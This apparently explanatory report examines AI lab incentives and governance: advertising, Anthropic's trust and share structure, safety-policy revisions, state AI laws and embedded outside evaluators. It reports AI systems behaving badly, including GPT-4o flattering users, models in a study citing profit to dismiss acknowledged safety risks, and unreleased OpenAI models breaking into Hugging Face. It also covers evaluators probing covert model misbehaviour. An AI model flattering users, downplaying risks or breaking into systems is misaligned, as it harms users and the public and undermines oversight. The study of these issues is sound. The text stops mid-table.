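Advertising gives OpenAI a stronger reason to keep people talking than subscriptions do. Suppose each message costs the company half a cent to answer. It makes $15 a month from a subscriber who pays $20 and sends 1,000 messages, but only $5 from one who sends 3,000. If each message from a free user earns one cent from ads, the company makes $5 from a user who sends 1,000 messages and $15 from one who sends 3,000.

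Subscriptions can also cause harm, because they reward a company for making customers unwilling to cancel. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is among the least likely to cancel. GPT-4o began flattering users nearly a year before ChatGPT had ads. Selling to businesses creates better incentives in this respect, because an employer wants accurate work from the software and doesn't benefit from employees becoming attached to it.

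OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, appear to users it believes are under 18, or appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. The last rule helps because a long conversation with a distressed user then costs OpenAI money without earning any. But it works only if the software detects the distress, and a user's chats may still reveal a great deal to the company. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that both OpenAI and Meta plan to target ads using data from their AI products.

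### Models that pursue profit on instruction

A company can also give a model a commercial goal in its instructions, without retraining it. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested what happens when a model with such a goal reads ambiguous evidence about safety.

In the experiment, eight models reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. One document showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Another showed a cluster of near-accidents on the night shift, and the third described a chemical on the border between two hazard categories. Each document also quoted a company expert who gave a reassuring explanation. One set of instructions contained only the job description and company policies. A second added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, and warned against both raising false alarms and missing real risks.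 A third spelled out the costs of each mistake. Each model read each document 50 times under each set of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials.

The profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the instruction, 60.5% with it, and 66.0% in the version that listed the costs of both mistakes. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but more often then cited profit as a reason to dismiss it.

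The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed risks over 15 points more often under the profit instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed. A developer can evidently build a model that resists the effect. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3.

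In So's view, this is a failure of alignment. A sceptic could reply that the models did as they were told, since investigations cost money and the documents had no clearly right answer. So's best evidence against this objection is that an equally forceful instruction to pursue safety barely changed the results. But instructions to use "sound business judgment" shifted the results about as much as the profit instruction did, so the cause may be business language in general. The effect also disappears when the danger is obvious. All eight models are now well behind the best available, and each trial used a single document, whereas a real company's software would process many documents and have people checking its work. Repeating the main experiment costs about $123, so a company could run the same comparison to test how its own instructions affect a newer model.

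## Anthropic: an independent trust, founder votes and a stock market listing

Anthropic chose to restrain itself, whereas two attorneys general made OpenAI, which began as a charity, keep its nonprofit board in control. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and would eventually elect most of Anthropic's directors. Just before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

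### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, divides money and votes among five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
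| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of any directors the trust does not choose. Public shareholders can vote, but they lose whenever the founders vote together against them.

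Class A holders' votes matter when the founders can't reach the majority among themselves that they need to vote the Class F share. Lichtenberg explains that its votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that Class A holders support by 60 to 40 would pass by 60 to 40. With seven founders, a yes-or-no question can end in a tie only if someone abstains, but once one of them leaves, three could oppose three. The Class F share disappears after there have been fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow down any investor trying to take it over.

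Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of this stake. The Class F share lets them keep their votes even after giving away up to 98% of their stake. Zuckerberg sought a similar arrangement in 2016 but dropped it after investors sued. Anthropic's public shareholders, however, knew the terms before they bought. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. That is a large sacrifice by the other shareholders, but giving money away doesn't make Claude safer.

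The trust had four trustees and an empty seat in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the group well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Paul Christiano, an earlier trustee, had expertise in AI safety. He left in 2024 for a government job and now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

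### If the trust's directors want to delay a model

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when commercial pressure and safety conflict. Suppose the trust chose four of the board's seven members, and the other three are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president) and a director elected in the general vote. Tests of a new model then turn up something worrying. The trust's four directors want to delay its release for three months, while the founders think the safeguards are good enough.

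If the four directors stay united, they win four to three. Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so the founders can't use their 50.1% to overrule them. The founders can't dismiss the four directors either, because only the trust can. If Dario Amodei released the model anyway, the board could replace him.

But the founders need to persuade only one of the four, and they know the model much better than any outside director. They would also have a lot of money at stake, while the trustees would have none. If the delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, including $200 million from the part he or she plans to keep.

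An empty seat would change the result. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie on the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. During that time the board would have split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have released the model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but it held a majority for only about a month. The trustees could have restored the majority themselves by filling the seat.

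The trustees have less power if they want a delay and their own directors don't. Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the directors and, if that fails, replace them, but a model could be on sale before they find suitable replacements. The rules before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of a few major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

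If the founders lost the vote, they could threaten to leave and take the staff with them, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI. They could also try to overrule the trust.

### Who can end the trust?

Until the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's power without its consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not publish the full terms. loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement. That agreement was still secret in early October, so outsiders couldn't tell how secure the trustees were.

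Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving this power to the founders and employees acting together. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on certain protections in the company's structure. Public shareholders can't remove the trust on their own, so a campaign by impatient fund managers no longer threatens it. But the founders, whose judgment the trust is supposed to check, are now one of the two groups that can together overrule it. Anthropic's employees could join them by voting, without having to organise a revolt as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

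The founders would still have to convince their staff, many of whom joined because they worry about AI. But those employees also own shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how this can pull staff towards profit. If the trust lost its special share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL. That is much weaker protection, because nobody outside the company could dismiss directors who neglected them.

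### Fried and Reiter: can guardians do too much?

Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors are right to want a way to remove mission guardians. A company that appoints guardians believes that it should serve society as well as investors, and that directors chosen by investors won't do so. It must also believe that guardians who answer only to themselves will do better.

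A company can pay its managers according to profit, but nobody can reward a guardian for success because there is no agreed measure of how much an AI lab has benefited humanity. Most critics, including Weiss, conclude that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter agree but add that a guardian without supervision or incentives may also do too much. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", a guardian harms investors and also sets back the mission.

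Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened and lawsuits followed. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors failed to end the sales, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

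Their other example is OpenAI, where they think Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors and also set back the mission, because he returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

An investor override like Anthropic's original one, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", reduces this danger. It also makes guardians less useful, because they know that investors can remove them if they cost too much. Fried and Reiter think the public would gain little from guardians at only one or two labs, since other labs would take the business those labs refused. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. According to Fortune (2026), Fried expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement if the company's structure made a listing difficult.

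The argument depends on very few companies. Fried and Reiter know of only three whose guardians can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Mission-led bodies also control Patagonia and Bosch, but those companies have no outside investors. The arrangements at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both failed, though the one at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

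Both failures can also support the opposite lesson, that more power might have served the guardians' missions better than an override. In each case, the guardians took a drastic step that someone else had the practical power to cancel. Unilever could reverse the Ben & Jerry's decision because it controlled the operations, and OpenAI's staff could undo Altman's dismissal because Microsoft offered them jobs. OpenAI's later record is encouraging too, since its Safety and Security Committee has delayed two models without any crisis, even though investors still cannot remove its members.

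Anthropic's experience is little evidence of whether a kill switch works. Fried and Reiter suggest that the kill switch may explain why the company has avoided trouble, but the trust didn't choose a majority of the directors until April 2026. Before then, the trust's directors were in the minority and could hardly have overreached, even without a kill switch.

In 2023, three lawyers who helped design the trust, John Morley of Yale Law School, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, argued that benefit corporation law lets directors consider the public but still lets investors elect and dismiss them. Directors therefore may put safety first but have little reason to. The trust changes who can dismiss them. Anthropic expected serious conflicts between its mission and its investors to be rare, and it included the failsafe because the structure was an experiment that might go wrong.

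### The promise to pause

Anthropic made three of its hardest decisions between February and early April 2026, before the trust had its majority, so they are better evidence about the founders than about the trust.

One of these decisions concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The policy calls for stricter safeguards when models have more dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

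| Date | Change to the policy |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | First version promises to pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities |
| October 2024 | Allows up to six months between rounds of testing, instead of three |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring the next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to stop training without regard to what rivals do |

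Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that stricter level of security. Lowering the standard made it easier to meet, though few companies of any kind could keep out a skilled spy with legitimate access.

The policy did impose some costs. Opus 4 came with filters that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that such filters accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Hardly any customer would pay extra for them, and λ, the share of harm that falls on the company, is low for a catastrophe on that scale. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't explain this spending well.

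The promise to pause was different, because Anthropic never announced a pause under it. On 24 February 2026, TIME reported that the company had decided to drop the promise. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who oversaw the policy, told the magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new version of the policy, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

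The race model gives some support to this condition, since a lab that stops when it is behind just lets someone less careful win. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, also reasonably argued that a rigid rule tempts staff to decide that a model has not crossed the line. But Anthropic could have dealt with that temptation by letting outsiders judge. Instead, its own leaders, who have billions of dollars at stake, decide whether it is ahead and how great the danger is. Anthropic made the promise when catastrophe seemed distant and the promise cost nothing, then dropped it once it might have become expensive. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training in August 2026, though only after its models had broken into another company.

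### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company limited access to roughly 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

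Anthropic gave up some sales, but probably fewer than it would seem. The model was expensive to run, and the company was short of computing power for its existing products. After the free credits ran out, participants paid five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Large companies around the world also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had the strongest hacking model.

Commercial interest supported the decision in another way. If criminals had used Mythos to rob banks, investigators might have traced the attacks to it, and many of the victims would have been Anthropic's own customers. λ is much higher for such harm than for most risks from AI. A careful company with no mission might well have done the same, and OpenAI also limited its own hacking models to vetted users. The restrictions worked imperfectly. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised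 people had been using Mythos through a contractor's systems.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. It allowed most military uses of Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to agree and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if he refused. That label is intended for suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage.

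Amodei refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI revealed its own agreement to work on classified networks, all on the same day.

The contract was worth about five days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away every company that also worked for the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions might cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

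A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In a separate challenge, an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. The public reaction helped Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the weekend after the refusal, and the company's total revenue kept growing quickly. Still, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors in October.

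Anthropic couldn't have counted on winning in court or gaining customers when it refused, so the refusal is the best evidence that its founders will risk a great deal of money for a principle. But they also needed to keep their staff, many of whom would have objected to giving in. Google's founders, whose company was far richer, faced a similar choice two months later and let the deal go ahead.

The refusal did less to prevent harm, because the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models, and soon Google's, for the work that Anthropic turned down. Fried and Reiter expect this outcome when only one lab refuses. But OpenAI and Google did have to say publicly what limits they had accepted.

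### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done. Five days earlier METR, an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

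Safety researchers worry about this threshold because AI that improves AI could leave people too little time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. But reaching it would be good news for investors. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus centres on having AI develop better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's business plan therefore aims for an event that its safety policy treats as a danger.

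Anthropic was no longer promising to stop on its own, and it went ahead with the listing. It priced the shares eight days after the announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on 19 November. They closed the next day at $88.91, 7% above the offer price. Admitting that it had reached the threshold does not seem to have deterred investors.

The listing may have made Anthropic more candid, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can owe them large damages, while one that publishes an overoptimistic risk report faces much less legal risk. Securities law protects shareholders rather than the public, but in this case both needed the same information.

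### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that decisions it makes for safety may reduce shareholders' returns. Few companies would include either warning, although lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told. The warnings therefore protect Anthropic if it puts safety first, but they don't require it to do so.

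Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants investors to see it as fairly normal. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but it will adopt its other ideas for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with the policy of February 2026. It also means the public can't rely on the trust or the founders as a substitute for rules that bind every lab.

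Anthropic has more money than most labs to pay for caution. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering covered 1.127 billion shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's proceeds at about $117 billion, including a private sale held at the same time. Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand. No single investor could now force the trust to give in by threatening to cut off funding, which is the threat in Weiss's example.

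Google, which sells Anthropic computing power, bought about $10 billion of its shares. In return, the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $16.8 billion.

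Anthropic must therefore keep growing quickly. It could easily afford to delay one model by a few weeks, but a year without new models could leave it unable to pay for data centres it has already promised to use. Shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but the founders have signed contracts that make a long pause very expensive, which limits what the trust's directors can realistically demand.

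### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, two months before the listing. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, reported a surge of public attention to the subject afterwards.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk. He thereby conceded much of what Coxon said about the danger. The two differ mainly over whether Anthropic should keep building more powerful models in the meantime.

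Anthropic usually defends itself by arguing that others will build powerful AI regardless, so it is better to have a careful lab among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models and influence rivals and governments. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its handling of Mythos give this some support. But the argument could justify almost any risk as long as a competitor is willing to take a bigger one, and Anthropic's own progress puts pressure on those competitors. The argument is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

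In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who care most about safety to leave the leading labs. Such resignations would put pressure on a lab that can't replace its best researchers. But at Anthropic, unlike at most companies, employees now have a formal vote on parts of the governance structure. If those most worried about safety resign, the founders would need the consent of a less worried group to overrule the trust.

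## State laws, outside reviewers and the companies' political spending

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board each restrain only one company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to every large developer of frontier models, whoever controls it. These laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but they leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

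### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect the following January. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", the companies in this group that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

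The bill requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to CalMatters. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. These summaries matter because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

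Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Another law firm, ZwillGen, describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on them. Customers won't learn from it which lab had the problem, because the report will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

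New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower figures.

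Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two and takes effect on the same day as New York's. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which no other state requires (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Earlier proposals in California included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but SB 53 has neither, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

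SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not stop employees who work on these risks from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report internally. New York's general labour law already protects employees who report serious public dangers. California's rule would only partly have addressed the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, because it covers reports of danger or illegality, not general criticism of the company.

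### How much is a $1 million fine?

California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

| Company | Revenue | Time to take in $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest large developer | $500 million a year | 17.5 hours |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 13 minutes |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 8 minutes |
| Meta | $201 billion in 2025 | Under 3 minutes |
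| Alphabet | About $403 billion in 2025 | Just over 1 minute |

The OpenAI figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The fine is too small to affect whether a company releases a model. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by only 1%, delaying it for a week would cost the company about $13 million. If Anthropic cared only about money, it would rather pay the maximum fine 12 times than wait. A court could count one episode as many violations, but nobody knows yet how courts will count them.

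The laws may do more through the information they produce. In the harm-sharing model, λ is low partly because outsiders can't trace harm to a company or show that it knew of the danger. A published framework gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's conduct, and an incident report shows that the company knew of the danger by a certain date. Injured people, investors and business customers can use some of this evidence in cases worth far more than $1 million. But the reports to California are confidential, so they help the state much more than anyone else.

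### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so promising more increases the risk of a penalty. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, claimed that the company had broken SB 53 by skipping safeguards its framework required.

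The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

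The safeguards column contains no such condition, which supports the Midas Project. The neighbouring column, which describes the danger, does mention long-range autonomy, and this gives OpenAI an argument. The critics' reading is more natural, but the wording is ambiguous, and a company facing a penalty is entitled to rely on that.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed". California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in.

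### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it the company's framework under SB 53. It also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
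| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
| Model reaches the top danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
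| Models used only internally | Covers major internal agents, and any model at the top level | Covers them "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it judges it necessary, available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges danger levels and safeguards, then advises management | Advises on whether the risk is acceptable |
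| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may reduce its own, under three conditions | No such clause |

*Not For Private Gain* calls the new framework "watered-down", which is fair for the two most important clauses. The new framework and the older Preparedness Framework describe the top level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at that level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach it. OpenAI had already paused some of its training. If it had continued, it would have broken a promise that is missing from the new framework, which is the one California can enforce. The new framework's limited coverage of internal models is also a serious gap after Hugging Face.

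The other changes are smaller or are improvements. The promise of outside testing was always conditional, and the older framework already allowed management to act without the Safety Advisory Group. The new framework covers smaller disasters and does not allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards because a rival has. It also adds manipulation as a risk, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets no danger levels for it.

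OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. A good argument for keeping them apart is that if every ambitious promise carried a penalty, lawyers might remove such promises from both documents, and the public would lose a standard that has some effect. Anthropic made the same choice in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

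The fine is so small that it does little to deter violations and gives a company little reason to promise less. If OpenAI thought it had a 5% chance of breaking a promise and paying the maximum, the expected fine would be $50,000. An official finding that it had broken an AI safety law would be much more damaging, especially to a company preparing to sell shares. OpenAI can avoid such a finding by keeping its strongest promises outside the framework it designates. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum terms, such as when development must stop, instead of listing the topics a framework must cover.

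### Scoring the companies' promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies had promised by December 2025. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers quoted the relevant text and explained their judgment for each of the 780 scores.

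Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best practices would earn 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

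Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company would score well for an excellent document it ignored and badly for a vague one, however careful its staff. The scores also predate OpenAI's second framework and Anthropic's February 2026 revision. But written promises are what matter under SB 53. The study found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and a regulator can hardly prove that a company failed to consider something.

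### METR's staff at Anthropic

Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so for now outsiders can examine a lab's internal work only with its permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

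Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first test was METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could intensify the race. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question in the report.

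Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, including criticism of the August risk report. That makes the arrangement much more useful than a review whose results the company can suppress.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

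| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the software that monitors models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
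| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of review, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

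By Apollo Research's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can also get time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, according to one of the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes more sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit than for evidence that managers ignored a warning.

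The most important restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under those terms, the public would have learned nothing from Transluce about the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release but apparently has no staff of its own. This could help the committee more than a public report would.

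Goodfire's role is closer to ordinary contract work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

Outside reviewers are less independent than the bank examiners Anthropic compares them with. Examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas the labs choose their reviewers, agree the terms and can decline to renew them. Competition has helped so far, since Altman made his promise after Anthropic had announced its own programme. But if one lab ended its programme without consequences, competition could lead others to do the same.

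### Committees on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who writes the next laws. They had already taken sides over SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among its opponents. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. AI companies and their investors spent much more on the 2026 elections.

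| Committee | Main funders | Sums | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
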